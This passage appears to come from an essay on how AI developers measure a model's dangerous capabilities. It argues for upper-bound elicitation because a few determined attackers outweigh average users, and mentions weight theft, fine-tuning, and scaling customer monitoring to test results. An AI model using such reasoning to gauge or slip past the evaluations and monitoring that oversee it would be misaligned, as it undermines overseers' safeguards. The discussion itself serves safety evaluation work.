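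A few users can matter more than the average user. Suppose the model has a million users, who find 12% of the flaws on average, but ten of them are as skilled and persistent as the testers and can each find 60%. Those ten raise the average by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but if they are criminals, they determine how much damage the model does. Google DeepMind adds that other people may put much more effort into eliciting a dangerous ability than the company puts into assessing it, so its tests have to err on the side of caution.

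Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does to get results from a model. In this area, it may also judge a model by how much the model speeds up the company's own staff. The exception is sensible because when the developer is the most determined user, its ordinary use is already close to the upper bound of what the model can do.

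The objection is right about harm that nobody intends. If the danger is that the bank trusts a clean report and overlooks a flaw, the relevant figure is the 88% of flaws the model misses in ordinary use. The score of 60 would make the model look safer than it is.

It also has some force when the testers have more access than any attacker. Someone who can only send prompts to the company's servers can't fine-tune the model unless the company offers that service. But an attacker might steal the weights, and Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover theft as well as ordinary access. The company could therefore measure two upper bounds. If its testers found 48 flaws without fine-tuning and 60 with it, the company could use the 48 to help decide how closely to monitor its customers and the 60 to help decide how well to guard the weights.
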